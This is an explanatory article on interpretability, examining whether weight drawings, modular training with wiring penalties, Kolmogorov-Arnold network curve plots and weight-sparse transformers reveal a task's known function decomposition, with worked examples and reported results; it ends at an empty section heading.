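# Visual Checks of Whether a Neural Network Has Learned a Task's True Decomposition

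## What does it mean for a network to have found a task's decomposition?

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, which a computer tunes on examples until the function's outputs come close to the desired ones. Nobody specifies how the network should compute those outputs, so interpretability researchers try to work out how it does by examining its internals. Some start with tasks whose inner structure they already know, called the ground-truth decomposition, such as a formula with intermediate quantities or a circuit of logic gates. They train a network on the task, plot its weights or activity, and look for the known parts in the plot. How far to trust such plots depends on what they are supposed to show, and "the network found the decomposition" can mean several different things.

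### Neurons, weights and training

A neuron, the basic computing element of a network, multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the sum. The result is a single number, the neuron's activation. A common nonlinear function is ReLU, which leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. For example, a ReLU neuron with weights 1 and −1, no bias, and inputs 0.3 and 0 has an activation of 0.3. If the weights were −1 and 1 instead, the activation would be 0. Neurons are arranged in layers, each feeding the next, and the layers between the input and output are called hidden layers. In a dense network, every neuron connects to every neuron in the next layer.

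Training begins with random weights. A program runs the network on examples, measures the error as a single number (the loss), and slightly adjusts every weight in the direction that lowers the loss. It repeats this many thousands of times, a process called gradient descent. A number called the seed sets the random choices, so a different seed gives a different trained network even on identical data.

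Pruning removes weights or neurons that contribute little, usually with retraining afterwards. In *Neural Sculpting*, Patil, Michael and Dovrolis (2023) score each neuron by an estimate of how much the loss would change if its activation were 0, remove the lowest-scoring neurons, retrain, and repeat. When the smaller network can no longer match the original's accuracy, they return to the last version that did and continue in smaller steps. Ablation is a diagnostic in which a researcher switches off part of a finished network to see how the output changes.

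### Function graphs

A function graph is a diagram of a decomposition. Each node computes a simple function of the nodes feeding into it, and no path loops back. A formula that Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, used as a training task makes a convenient example:

y = √((x₁ − x₂)² + (x₃ − x₄)²)

This is the straight-line distance between two points in a plane. With the inputs 0.3, 0, 0.4 and 0, the graph runs as follows.

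| Node | Fed by | Value |
|---|---|---|
| a = (x₁ − x₂)² | x₁, x₂ | 0.09 |
| b = (x₃ − x₄)² | x₃, x₄ | 0.16 |
| I = a + b | a, b | 0.25 |
| y = √I | I | 0.5 |

Patil and colleagues focus on two properties that sub-functions, the pieces of such a graph, can have. Sub-functions are input-separable if they draw on non-overlapping sets of nodes. Here a and b are input-separable, since a does not depend on x₃ or x₄ and b does not depend on x₁ or x₂. A sub-function is reused if its result feeds two or more later nodes. Nothing in the distance formula is reused, but if the task also asked for a second output, such as 1 − I, the sub-function I would feed both outputs and so be reused.

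Squaring occurs twice in the formula, on different inputs, but Patil and colleagues do not count that as reuse. Data flows through a plain network along fixed routes, so the network has to learn squaring once for x₁ − x₂ and again for x₃ − x₄.

### Recovery, use and arrangement

Suppose a trained network outputs 0.5 for the inputs above. The claim that it found the decomposition might mean that I is recoverable from its activations, that its output depends on I, or that its neurons and weights are arranged in the same way as the function graph.

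Recovery is the easiest criterion to meet. To test for it, a researcher records a layer's activations on many inputs, fits a simple formula that predicts I from them (a probe), and checks the predictions on new inputs. The usual score is R², which is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for doing no better than always guessing the average. Sometimes a single neuron is enough to predict I. Liu and colleagues trained a network on the distance formula with a penalty that favoured few and short connections, and the one neuron still active in one of its hidden layers closely tracked a shifted and rescaled version of I. In their fit, the output is roughly 1.60 × √(activation − 1.24), so an activation near 1.34 stands for I = 0.25. The shift and rescaling are harmless because a probe can correct for them.

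A neuron could track I perfectly, though, and still not affect the output because its outgoing weights are zero. Probes alone show only what a researcher can decode, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*. A causal claim needs an intervention. For the distance formula, a researcher can run the network on a second set of inputs, 0.6, 0, 0.8 and 0, for which both I and y equal 1. The researcher then copies the activations that supposedly carry I from that run into the run on 0.3, 0, 0.4 and 0, leaves the rest alone, and lets the network finish. If the output depends on I as it does in the formula, it should change from 0.5 to 1.

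Ablation is a blunter instrument. Setting Liu and colleagues' neuron to 0 would not set I to 0, because I = 0 corresponds to an activation of about 1.24. It would push the neuron outside its normal range, and a damaged output would then show that the neuron matters without showing what it carries. (In that particular network the dependence follows from the wiring anyway, since everything the later layers receive has to pass through the one active neuron. Dense networks offer no such shortcut.)

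Philosophers have reasons to require slightly more of an internal state than that the network uses it. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) adopts three conditions for a state to represent a property: it carries information about the property, the system uses that information for the task, and the state can be wrong. The swap above also addresses the last condition. When the swap forces I to 1 on inputs whose true I is 0.25, the network gives a wrong distance because the intermediate value is wrong.

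Arrangement concerns the wiring. The inputs x₁ and x₂ should reach the neurons that compute a, while x₃ and x₄ should not, and the two paths should meet only at I. In a dense network every input has some path to every later neuron, so "should not reach" has to mean "reaches only through very small weights", and a researcher has to decide how small before counting edges. The distance graph has seven edges. If the graph extracted from the network has six and five of them are right, precision is 5/6, recall is 5/7, and F1, which combines the two, is 0.77. Even a perfect score doesn't show what values the edges carry. A network with this wiring could pass on |x₁ − x₂| = 0.3 instead of the squared difference, 0.09, and do the squaring later.

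In practice, there is a large gap between how well intermediate quantities can be recovered from a network and how well the network appears to use them. In *Learning Computational Structure for Sample-Efficient Prediction*, Zhou, Dovrolis and Mussmann (2026) trained ordinary dense networks on functions of eight inputs, each built as a tree of two-input functions. Linear probes on the first hidden layer recovered the four lowest-level intermediate quantities with an R² of about 0.8. When the researchers swapped those quantities between runs, the outputs matched the function graph's predictions with an R² of only 0.33 to 0.41. Networks wired in advance to mirror the graph scored 0.55 to 0.63 on the same test, so that range is a fairer comparison than a perfect score of 1. The test also looks for a separate set of directions in the activations for each quantity, so a network could score low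 and still use the quantities in a more tangled form.

### Knowing the task and knowing the mechanism

In this field, "the answer is known" can mean that we understand the task or that we understand how a trained network performs it. Someone can know the distance formula without knowing how a network trained on it works, and there may be other valid ways to break the task down.

Geiger and colleagues describe a task with four inputs in two pairs, where the output is positive if both pairs match or both pairs differ. Its function graph has one node for "x₁ equals x₂", one for "x₃ equals x₄", and an output node that compares the two. For inputs of 0 and 1, they wrote a network by hand. Two of its neurons compute ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁), so their activations are equal exactly when x₁ = x₂. Two more neurons do the same for x₃ and x₄. Because they chose the weights themselves, they already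 know where the network represents the intermediate answers.

In earlier work, Geiger and other colleagues studied a network that had learned this kind of task by gradient descent. They could find no groups of neurons that played the roles of the intermediate nodes. They found the roles after rotating the space of activations, which means reading a layer along directions that each mix several neurons. Researchers call the chosen set of directions a basis, and the individual neurons are only one possible basis. A neuron-by-neuron picture of that network would have suggested that the decomposition was missing.

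When a picture of a trained network doesn't match the formula, either the network works some other way or the picture shows the wrong thing, and we can't tell which from the formula alone. To avoid this ambiguity, researchers also test their methods on networks with known mechanisms. *Tracr* (2023) compiles such networks, and *InterpBench* (2024) trains networks to implement a prescribed mechanism.

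### Why parts might exist, and why training might miss them

There is a general argument for expecting useful tasks to have parts. Danhofer, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, call a function of d inputs compositionally sparse if one can build it from constituent functions that each depend on at most a fixed number of variables, however large d is, and if the number of constituents grows no faster than some power of d. The distance formula qualifies, with four constituents of at most two inputs each.

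They prove that every efficiently computable function is compositionally sparse. The main idea of the proof is that a program that finishes in a reasonable number of steps translates into a circuit with a reasonable number of logic gates, each with only a few inputs.

Compositional sparsity affects how large a network must be. To approximate a compositionally sparse function of d inputs to within an error ε, a network with one hidden layer may need a number of weights that grows like ε⁻ᵈ, whereas a deep network whose structure matches the function graph needs a number that grows like dε⁻². With 20 inputs and an error of 0.1, ignoring constants, these rates give 10²⁰ weights for the shallow network and 2,000 for the deep one.

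But the small network in this theorem already has the function graph's shape. The theorem is about what deep networks can represent, and Danhofer and colleagues say explicitly that it does not guarantee learning from input–output pairs. They cite a cryptographic result for the worst case. If one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute and hard to invert), then no efficient method can learn some circuits of modest size from examples alone. Many narrower families of functions are learnable, including staircase functions, whose complicated terms build on simpler ones step by step. If the training data include separate examples for each constituent function, most of the difficulty disappears, provided each constituent is itself learnable. A visual check usually concerns the harder case, where the network is trained only on inputs and final outputs. Danhofer and colleagues list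 as open questions whether gradient descent alone finds the constituents in that case and, when a function has several decompositions, which one a network learns.

Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) summarise the point as "existence is not emergence" in *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*. They started with networks that an evolutionary process with human selection had produced, and that already drew certain images using reusable parts. They kept the wiring of such a network, gave it fresh weights and trained it by gradient descent. The original organisation only partly returned, even though a solution with the right parts was known to exist for that wiring.

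### What correct outputs leave open

Testing a network's outputs is simpler than examining its internals, but may not reveal how the network works. Barez and colleagues note that two models with the same input–output behaviour may compute in radically different ways, one from features that hold up generally and the other from brittle shortcuts. Suppose x₃ and x₄ were equal in every training and test example. A network that computed |x₁ − x₂| and ignored the other two inputs would score perfectly, but given 0.3, 0, 0.4 and 0, it would output 0.3.

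Wider testing would catch that particular shortcut. A logic task with four binary inputs has only 16 cases, so a researcher can check them all, and the network's internals then make no difference to its correctness on those inputs. When inputs are continuous or numerous, no test set covers every case, so internal organisation could matter. A network that computes a and b separately and then adds them has what it needs to handle a new pairing of familiar a and b values, whereas one that has fitted the four-dimensional input space region by region may not.

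Zhou and colleagues' experiments give this some support. They compared dense networks with networks of the same size whose wiring they had fixed to follow the function graph, using training sets of 512 to 32,768 examples. They measured error on new inputs, scaled so that always guessing the average gives an error of 1. Averaged over the training-set sizes, error on the tree-shaped tasks was 0.633 for the dense networks and 0.388 for the pre-wired ones. On tasks with reused parts, the figures were 0.271 and 0.044, a similar difference but a much larger ratio, about six to one. The new inputs came from the same range as the training inputs, so these figures are evidence about learning from limited data more than about performance in unfamiliar conditions. Fixing the wiring also changes which functions a network can represent and how its training starts, so Zhou and colleagues treat the pre-wired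 networks as a reference point, not as a controlled test of the effect of organisation alone.

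## Can the decomposition be read off a drawing of the network's weights?

A connectivity graph, which draws each neuron as a point and each weight as a line between two points, seems like the obvious way to check whether a network's wiring is arranged like the function graph. Liu and colleagues, who trained the distance-formula network described above, colour positive weights blue and negative ones red. They make each line's thickness proportional to the weight's size divided by the largest absolute weight in its layer. This keeps every layer visible, but thicknesses can be compared only within a layer. The thickest lines in two successive layers look equally thick even if one represents a weight of 5 and the other a weight of 0.1.

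### One network, many drawings

Each neuron in a layer receives a sum of contributions from the n neurons in the layer before:

a₁σ(w₁·x + b₁) + a₂σ(w₂·x + b₂) + … + aₙσ(wₙ·x + bₙ)

For neuron j, wⱼ denotes the incoming weights, bⱼ the bias and aⱼ the outgoing weight, and σ is the nonlinear function. The order of the terms doesn't affect the sum, so swapping two neurons along with their weights and biases doesn't change the function the network computes.

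A drawing of the weights depends on the order in which the neurons are drawn. The hand-written network of Geiger and colleagues has two neurons that read x₁ and x₂, followed by two that read x₃ and x₄. In that order, their connections form two separate bundles of lines. If the second and third neurons swap places, the bundles cross. A viewer can untangle four neurons by eye, but a layer of 20 has about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible orders, and most of them would hide any grouping.

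Line thickness is also partly arbitrary in ReLU networks. Multiplying a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias by 10 multiplies its activation by 10, and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 cancels the change. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) gives the general rule, which holds for any positive factor. In a drawing, the neuron's incoming lines would become thicker relative to its neighbours' lines and its outgoing lines thinner, with no change in what the network does. (Liu and colleagues' formula networks use a smoother function, SiLU, for which the rule doesn't hold exactly.)

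### Brain-Inspired Modular Training

Liu and colleagues suspect that artificial networks are less modular than brains because their neurons can be freely reordered. In a brain, a long connection takes more energy, space and time than a short one. In ordinary training, neither the loss nor the usual penalties depend on where a neuron sits, so nothing encourages related neurons to sit near each other. Earlier researchers had evolved tiny networks with a penalty on connections. Liu and colleagues applied the idea to gradient descent to make networks easier to read, and called the method Brain-Inspired Modular Training.

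The method first spaces the neurons in each layer evenly along a row of width A, with neighbouring rows a distance y* apart. The length d of a connection is the horizontal distance between its two neurons plus y*.

Training then minimises a loss with an added charge for wiring:

loss = prediction error + λ × (sum of d × |w| over all weights + sum of y* × |b| over all biases)

The number λ sets how much the wiring matters relative to accuracy. For the formula experiments, Liu and colleagues used A = 2 and y* = 0.1. A weight of 0.5 that runs straight to the next row then adds 0.05 to the penalty (before multiplying by λ), while the same weight running halfway across the drawing adds 0.55. A long connection survives only if it reduces the prediction error enough to offset its penalty. Setting A to 0 would make all connections equally long, which gives the standard L1 penalty. That penalty favours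 small weights, many of them close to zero, but does not depend on where the remaining connections run.

The last part of the method is swapping neurons, because gradient descent changes weights in small steps and can get stuck with a useful neuron on the wrong side of the drawing. Every 200 steps, the program ranks the neurons in each layer by the total size of their incoming and outgoing weights. For each of the top few, it finds the swap within the layer that would reduce the wiring penalty most, and makes it if it helps. The swaps don't change the network's predictions, because the order of neurons within a layer is arbitrary. Inputs and outputs can move too, so x₁ to x₄ may appear in a different order in the finished drawing.

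Liu and colleagues compared the ingredients on a task with two outputs, x₁x₄ + x₂x₃ and x₁x₄ − x₂x₃. The L1 penalty alone gave a fairly sparse network without clear modules. Adding the length penalty without swaps left some long connections. With all the ingredients, the drawing showed two parallel modules, and the test loss was lower than with L1 alone, though higher than with no penalty. They also tested how many of the smallest weights could be deleted from each network. The length penalty gave the best results with or without swaps, which suggests that swaps mostly make the drawing neater.

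### Three formulas

Liu and colleagues then chose formulas with three kinds of known structure, with all inputs drawn at random between −1 and 1.

The first task tested independence. The network had to output both x₂² + sin(πx₄) and (x₁ + x₃)³, which share no inputs, and the drawing split into two separate networks, each with the correct pair of inputs. The second task tested feature sharing, with outputs x₁², x₁² + x₂² and x₁² + x₂² + x₃². One hidden layer had only three active neurons, one for each square, and the outputs reused them. The third task tested composition with the distance formula, and a single active neuron tracked I.

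The table gives the average prediction error over five seeds.

| Task | No penalty | L1 penalty only | Brain-Inspired Modular Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | 5.2 × 10⁻³ | 7.9 × 10⁻³ | 7.4 × 10⁻³ |
| Feature sharing | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 8.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Distance formula | 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.8 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.3 × 10⁻³ |

For the distance formula, the squared error rose about elevenfold, so the typical error grew from about 0.011 to 0.036, on distances that average about 1. That is still a good fit, but the network in the readable drawing approximates the formula noticeably worse than the one that ordinary training produces.

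With so few lines left, Liu and colleagues could write down how the networks do their arithmetic. The independence network approximates x² as −1.33x + 1.84σ(1.53x), where σ is SiLU. At x = 0.5 this gives 0.30, while the true value is 0.25. The feature-sharing network squares its inputs differently, with two neurons feeding a third, and gets 0.24 for the same input. A function graph would have the same "square" node in both cases, so a match with the graph doesn't show how the network carries out each step.

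The method doesn't guarantee one neuron per quantity either. Liu and colleagues also applied it to a small transformer, the type of network behind language models. The transformer received one example of a rule y = wx and had to apply the rule to a new x, which makes w the natural intermediate quantity. Several of the neurons that the drawing showed as active correlated with w, but none determined it alone. Pairs of neurons encoded it nonlinearly.

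### Three branches in modular addition

In another experiment, a network learned to add two numbers modulo 59, which means keeping the remainder after dividing the sum by 59 (so 40 + 30 gives 11). Each number enters the network as a list of 32 trainable values, called an embedding. After training, the drawing looked like a tree with three parallel branches. In two of them the embeddings formed circles, a pattern also seen in other networks trained on this kind of task.

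The drawing shows three parallel branches, but not whether they are spare copies of one another, divide the inputs between them, or all work on every input. To find out more, Liu and colleagues switched off one branch at a time. Accuracy fell from 100% to 15.25%, 29.33% or 33.67%, depending on the branch.

Many inputs must need two or three of the branches. The drops in accuracy from removing each of the three branches add up to about 222 percentage points, and they would add up to at most 100 if each input needed only one branch. So the branches don't divide the inputs between them. They aren't spare copies either, because removing a spare copy would do no harm.

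Liu and colleagues compare the arrangement to majority voting, but a literal majority vote doesn't fit these numbers well. If at least two of the three branches voted for the right answer on every input, then after the loss of any one branch, at least one of the remaining two would still be right, and breaking ties at random would give at least 50% accuracy. It seems more likely that each branch scores every possible answer, and that the right answer reliably gets the highest total only when all three branches' scores are added. The ablations don't settle this, because switching off a branch may disturb the rest of the network in ways that a missing vote would not.

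The drawings also vary between training runs. When Liu and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of one millionth to the initial weights, the wiring between the second layer and the output changed considerably, although the modules stayed mostly in the same positions. Other seeds produced different numbers of branches, usually an odd number. All of the drawings had a tree shape, so that shape is better evidence about the task than the details of any one tree.

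Matching a drawing to a theory by counting neurons can mislead, as a related experiment shows. A network learned to combine reorderings of four objects. There are 24 such reorderings, and each can be represented as a 3 × 3 matrix, which has nine entries. The trained network had exactly nine active embedding neurons. Liu and colleagues tested whether the nine activations were a linear transformation of the matrix entries, but even the best fit left 56% of the squared size of the embeddings unexplained. They conjecture that the network combines several representations.

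### Faint lines and trained-in structure

Liu and colleagues draw every weight, but their graphs look sparse because the smallest weights appear as lines too thin to see. These weights can still matter, since 50 weights of 0.02 feeding the same neuron can together contribute as much as one weight of 1. A gap between two modules in the drawing is therefore weaker evidence that they are separate than it looks. Setting the faint weights to zero and measuring the error again would test whether the network depends on them.

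A more basic problem is that the training procedure rewards the structure that the viewer then sees. The distance-formula result proves that a network can fit the formula reasonably well while passing everything through one neuron that tracks I. It doesn't show that ordinary training finds such a network, and the evidence suggests that it usually doesn't. Liu and colleagues' distance-formula networks averaged 0.392 on a standard graph modularity score with the method and 0.145 without any penalty. According to *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025), which explores noise as another way to produce modules, gradient descent on large networks tends not to find modular solutions even when the task is inherently modular.

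An ordinary network can also have parts even if its drawing looks tangled. In *Growing Brains*, Liu, Khona and colleagues (2023) applied the method to a recurrent network, whose hidden neurons feed back into one another over time. The network learned 20 simple tasks modelled on animal experiments, and many of the tasks shared subtasks. Earlier work had found that such networks develop groups of neurons with similar roles, but the neurons in each group are scattered. With 400 hidden neurons on a square grid and a penalty on long connections, neurons with similar roles ended up next to each other, and the drawing showed coloured patches like regions of a brain.

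People easily see patches in random patterns, so the researchers compared the layout with 10,000 random shuffles of the important neurons. One measure was the number of neurons with no neighbour from their own group. The network trained with the length penalty was clearly different from the shuffles, but networks trained with an L1 penalty or no penalty were not. As the ordering symmetry predicts, an ordinary network can have groups of neurons with distinct roles while its layout is no more informative than a random one.

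### Later attempts to build readable networks

Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025), in *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, applied the length penalty and neuron swaps to reinforcement learning, where a network learns from rewards. Their networks moved an agent around a small grid to reach a goal or a key. As the penalty increased, separate modules appeared for movement along each axis. In the key task, both modules correctly kept their connections to the input indicating which key to fetch, since both need it.

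Soligo and colleagues consider reading such drawings subjective and hard to scale, so they used an algorithm to find the modules and then disabled them one at a time. Disabling a module cut forward and backward moves by 83% in one network, and up and down moves by 95% in another. The separation was weaker in a network with a lighter penalty, where disabling one module cut left and right moves by only 42%. At the point where modules appeared, the success rate had fallen by 11.4% and 12.5% in two obstacle-avoidance tasks and by 0.8% in the key task.

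They also found a practical use for the drawings. A network trained to play the video game Pong had strong connections from the opponent's position. The built-in opponent follows the ball, so its position indicates where the ball is, but this clue would fail against a different player. They retrained the network without that input, and it played almost as well. They could spot the problem from a thick line that shouldn't have been there, without a complete decomposition.

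Zhou and colleagues' method, Learned Wiring, has no penalty on wiring. Each neuron has a position in three-dimensional space, and neurons in neighbouring layers connect only if they are within a fixed distance of each other. Training adjusts positions and weights together, only to reduce prediction error. On tree-shaped tasks, Learned Wiring's scaled error averaged 0.508, compared with 0.592 for Brain-Inspired Modular Training and 0.633 for dense networks. So readable wiring doesn't have to reduce accuracy, at least when training data are limited and the task is built from small parts. On a task made of a single function of many inputs, the dense networks did better.

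The graphs that Zhou and colleagues extracted from the learned positions partly matched the true function graphs. Average F1 ranged from 0.48 to 0.78 across four groups of tasks, more than three times the average for untrained or randomised wiring. However, they had to compare activations with the known intermediate quantities to label the groups of neurons, so a viewer who didn't know those quantities would see clusters but not what they compute. They also found a gap between recovery and use in networks trained with Brain-Inspired Modular Training, as they had in their dense networks.

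Another approach removes the faint lines by training the network with most of its weights set to zero. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on Python code and kept only the largest weights after every training step. The sparsest models kept about 1 weight in 1,000. The researchers then searched for the smallest part of a model that could do a given task. One task was to close quoted text with the matching quotation mark, single or double. The drawing of the part that does this has 12 nodes and 9 edges, and it leaves nothing out. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, another indicates its type, and a later component copies the type to the end of the text.

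Gao and colleagues checked circuits like this in two ways. Freezing everything outside the circuits at its average activation preserved performance on the task, and removing the circuits badly damaged performance. Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than in dense models with the same overall loss. But sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more computation than dense models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues don't expect them ever to match the most capable models.

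Some of what the researchers learned from sparse models carried over to dense ones. One sparse model computed how deeply a list was nested by averaging a signal over all the preceding text. The researchers predicted that a long list would dilute the average and cause mistakes, and it did. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistakes. The researchers also trained sparse models alongside a dense one, with learned translations between their activations. When they changed a sparse model's representation of the quotation-mark type and translated the change into the dense model's activations, the dense model became much more likely to produce the other mark. They describe these results as preliminary.

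Individual weights are much harder to read in dense models than in sparse ones. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, set single weights to zero, recorded where in a body of text the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write a short rule describing those places. They counted a weight as interpretable if its rule held reliably on new text. In a sparse model, 9.6% of the nonzero weights passed, compared with 1.5% in a dense model of the same architecture. The sparse model from Gao and colleagues reached 15%, and a separate dense model 0.4%. Even in the sparse models, which were trained to make weights readable, most of the nonzero weights that a drawing would show had no short description that passed the test.

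## Does plotting a learned function on every connection reveal a formula's structure?

A wiring diagram shows which quantities a network combines, but not which functions it applies to them. A Kolmogorov-Arnold network (KAN) learns a separate function of one variable on every connection, so a researcher can plot each function as a curve. In *KAN*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) extended an older two-layer version of this design to networks of any width and depth. Two of them, Liu and Tegmark, had also developed Brain-Inspired Modular Training.

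### Curves in place of weights

In a KAN, the connections do all the nonlinear work and the neurons only add:

xⱼ′ = φⱼ₁(x₁) + φⱼ₂(x₂) + … + φⱼₙ(xₙ)

Here x₁ to xₙ are the activations in one layer, xⱼ′ is the activation of neuron j in the next layer, and φⱼᵢ is the learned function on the connection from neuron i to neuron j. Each φ is mainly a spline, a smooth curve made of short polynomial pieces. The number of pieces, called the grid size, limits how much detail the curve can have.

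The design is named after a theorem by Andrey Kolmogorov and Vladimir Arnold, which states that one-variable functions and addition are enough to build any continuous function of several variables on a bounded region. A trained KAN still may not display a familiar formula. The functions in the theorem can be too jagged to learn, and Faroughi, Mostajeran and colleagues (2026) point out in *Symbolic—KAN* that the theorem guarantees suitable functions exist but doesn't single out one set of them.

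Researchers describe a KAN's shape by listing the number of neurons in each layer, starting with the inputs. A [4, 2, 1, 1] network has four inputs, a hidden layer with two neurons, another with one, and one output. Since every neuron connects to every neuron in the next layer, the network has 4 × 2 + 2 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 11 curves.

Such a network can compute the distance formula exactly. Straight lines in the first layer give x₁ − x₂ and x₃ − x₄. Two parabolas square these differences, the next neuron adds the squares to get I, and a square-root curve gives the distance. That takes seven curves, one for each edge of the function graph, and the network's other four curves are flat. If the network passed on |x₁ − x₂| instead of (x₁ − x₂)², the plot would show a V where that parabola should be.

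The plot makes weak connections less visible, as a connectivity graph does. Liu and colleagues make the opacity of each curve proportional to tanh(3A), where A is the curve's magnitude. A curve with a magnitude of 0.01 has about 3% of the maximum opacity and is almost invisible. A curve with a magnitude of 0.5 has 91%, so all stronger curves look about equally dark.

### From curves to a formula

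Liu and colleagues show how to extract a formula from a trained network, using exp(sin(πx) + y²) as the example and starting from a [2, 5, 1] network.

First, they train it with two penalties that favour sparsity. One is the average size of each curve's output over the training inputs, summed over all curves. The other is an entropy term, which is low when a few curves account for most of that total. The entropy is ln 4, or about 1.39, for four equally large curves and 0 for a single curve. Without this term, the network kept many duplicate curves.

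A program then prunes the network, keeping a hidden neuron only if its largest incoming curve and its largest outgoing curve both have an average size above 0.01. In the example, pruning left one hidden neuron, giving a [2, 1, 1] network whose three curves looked like a sine, a parabola and an exponential.

The user then assigns a known function f to each curve, by eye or from the program's suggestions. The program finds the constants that make c·f(ax + b) + d fit the curve best. The constants are necessary because a KAN's neurons, much like ReLU neurons, can be rescaled without changing the network's output. For example, doubling a neuron's activation has no effect if the next curve is also made twice as wide.

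Finally, more training adjusts only the constants, which in the example gave 1.0 × exp(1.0y² + 1.0 sin(3.14x)). This step also tests the guesses, because the right formula should reduce the error on noise-free data to the limit of the computer's precision.

The same methods reduced a [4, 3, 3, 1] network trained on the distance formula to the expected [4, 2, 1, 1]. For division of positive numbers, they reduced a [2, 5, 1] network to [2, 1, 1], with two logarithms followed by an exponential. This network computes x/y as exp(log x − log y), so 6/3 becomes the exponential of 1.79 − 1.10 = 0.69, which is 2. A KAN can't divide directly, and the curves show how it divides using addition. The wiring alone wouldn't show this, because the network for exp(sin(πx) + y²) has the same [2, 1, 1] shape.

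Putting the curves on the connections seems to make the networks easier to read. When Liu and colleagues instead used ordinary weights on the connections and learned curves at the neurons, networks trained on the same formulas were much harder to read. Liu and colleagues suspect that the weights leave the curves too much freedom.

### A good fit with the wrong curves

In both the distance and division examples, the starting network had the right number of layers. A researcher who doesn't know the formula could easily start with too many, and the pruning step wouldn't fix this because it removes neurons but not layers.

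Bagrow and Bongard (2026), in *Optimized Architectures for Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks*, trained a [2, 2, 1, 1] network on z = sin(x + y²), which needs only a [2, 1, 1] network. The standard KAN fitted the data fairly well, but none of its seven curves resembled a straight line in x, a parabola in y or a sine. Its training did not penalize size, so this result is stronger evidence about plain KANs than about the full procedure with sparsity penalties and pruning.

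They then added edge gates, which multiply each curve by a number that ends up as either 0 or 1. Training penalizes every gate that stays open. The fit improved, and the first layer's curves now resembled x and y², but the sine was spread over the two remaining layers.

The gates can remove connections within a layer, but every path from input to output must still cross all three layers. A sine followed by a straight line would have been readable, but the penalty depends only on the number of curves, so it is the same for that arrangement as for two unfamiliar curves that combine to make a sine.

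Depth selection lets the network skip the extra layer. One version attaches an output to every layer, and training selects one of these outputs, which makes the later layers unnecessary. Another version sends the inputs and early results directly to later layers, so the gates can close off the layers in between. With edge gates and either version, the network could adjust both the number of curves and the number of layers.

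The benchmark formula x³ + x² + x has one variable and needs only one curve, but the standard KAN used 60, with a median error of 0.0011 over ten seeds. At the strongest penalty, edge gates alone reduced the number of curves to 10 but raised the error to 0.0055. Edge gates combined with a choice of output layer left one curve and an error below 0.0001.

Edge gates alone also reduced accuracy on the other nine benchmark formulas. Bagrow and Bongard combine error, number of curves and depth into one score, where 1 is the best result on a given dataset. Averaged over their datasets, edge gates alone scored 0.124, and edge gates with output selection scored 0.981. Part of this gap comes from how the score is defined, because it favors shallow networks, which edge gates alone can't produce. These figures don't measure whether the curves resemble the formula's components. The evidence for that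 comes from the sin(x + y²) example.

### How much the formula depends on the training run

Liu and colleagues report that even in their original experiments, unlucky random seeds sometimes left a larger network than necessary after pruning.

In their work on knots, the formula they got depended heavily on the network's shape. Mathematicians had found that a knot's signature, a whole number associated with each knot, closely follows an expression in three geometric measurements, λμᵣ / (μᵣ² + μᵢ²). KANs with shapes [3, 1], [3, 1, 1] and [3, 2, 1] produced different formulas, which predicted the signature with 62.6%, 71.9% and 84.0% accuracy. The third formula agreed almost perfectly with the mathematicians' expression (r² = 0.997) but looked nothing like it, with exponentials, sines and arctangents nested inside one another. The researchers got a similar-looking fraction only when they assumed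 in advance that the answer was a ratio of polynomials.

Matching curves to known functions adds uncertainty, because different functions can look almost identical over a short range. For x between −0.5 and 0.5, √2 × tanh(x/√2) stays within 0.001 of sin x. At x = 3, the tanh expression is 1.37 and sin x is 0.14.

Sovrano, Losavio and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Symbolic Regression for Robustness-Improved Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, studied this problem on ten physics formulas with a library of 25 candidate functions. The standard method chooses the best match for each curve separately. An alternative method inserts each candidate into the network, briefly retrains all of it, and keeps the candidate that gives the lowest overall error. On one formula, squared test error over three seeds averaged 1,310 (standard deviation 2,210) with the standard method and 0.74 (standard deviation 0.39)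 with the alternative.

They also varied the hidden width from 5 to 100, the strength of the sparsity penalty from 0.0001 to 0.1, and the number of pruning rounds from 1 to 5, changing one setting at a time. On another formula, the median error across these settings was 9.49 for the standard method and 0.021 for the alternative method combined with a different curve type built from bell-shaped bumps. Choosing functions by their effect on the whole network gave the lowest median error on seven of the ten formulas. On the other three, matching curves one at a time did best, but only with the curves built from bell-shaped bumps.

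Sovrano and colleagues say that the standard method often returned different formulas after minor changes, though they systematically measured only test error. A large test error shows that the extraction failed, but a formula with a small error can still have the wrong structure.

The range of inputs used for pruning can also change which neurons appear most important. The standard pruning score depends on a curve's average size, so a flat curve at a height of 5 scores highly even though its output doesn't depend on its input. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Shift-Invariant Attribute Scoring for Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks via Shapley Value*, trained [2, 5, 1] networks to multiply two numbers between −1 and 1. On the full range, the second hidden neuron scored highest, at 0.45, and the first scored 0.19. On either half of the range, the first scored higher than the second.

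Pruning a network using scores from half the range produced the formula −0.01x₂ + 0.01 exp(x₁) plus a constant, instead of x₁x₂. Each curve in the wrong formula matched its assigned function with an R² of at least 0.96, so close matches for individual curves do not guarantee that the whole formula is correct.

Fan and colleagues recovered the product when they scored neurons by their Shapley values instead. A neuron's Shapley value is how much the network's average output changes when the neuron joins a group of the others, averaged over all possible groups. The standard score also led to a wrong formula in one of three other tasks, and both scores gave the same formula in the other two. Each comparison used one trained network because a person had to guide the matching.

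### Nearly 900,000 curves in a language model

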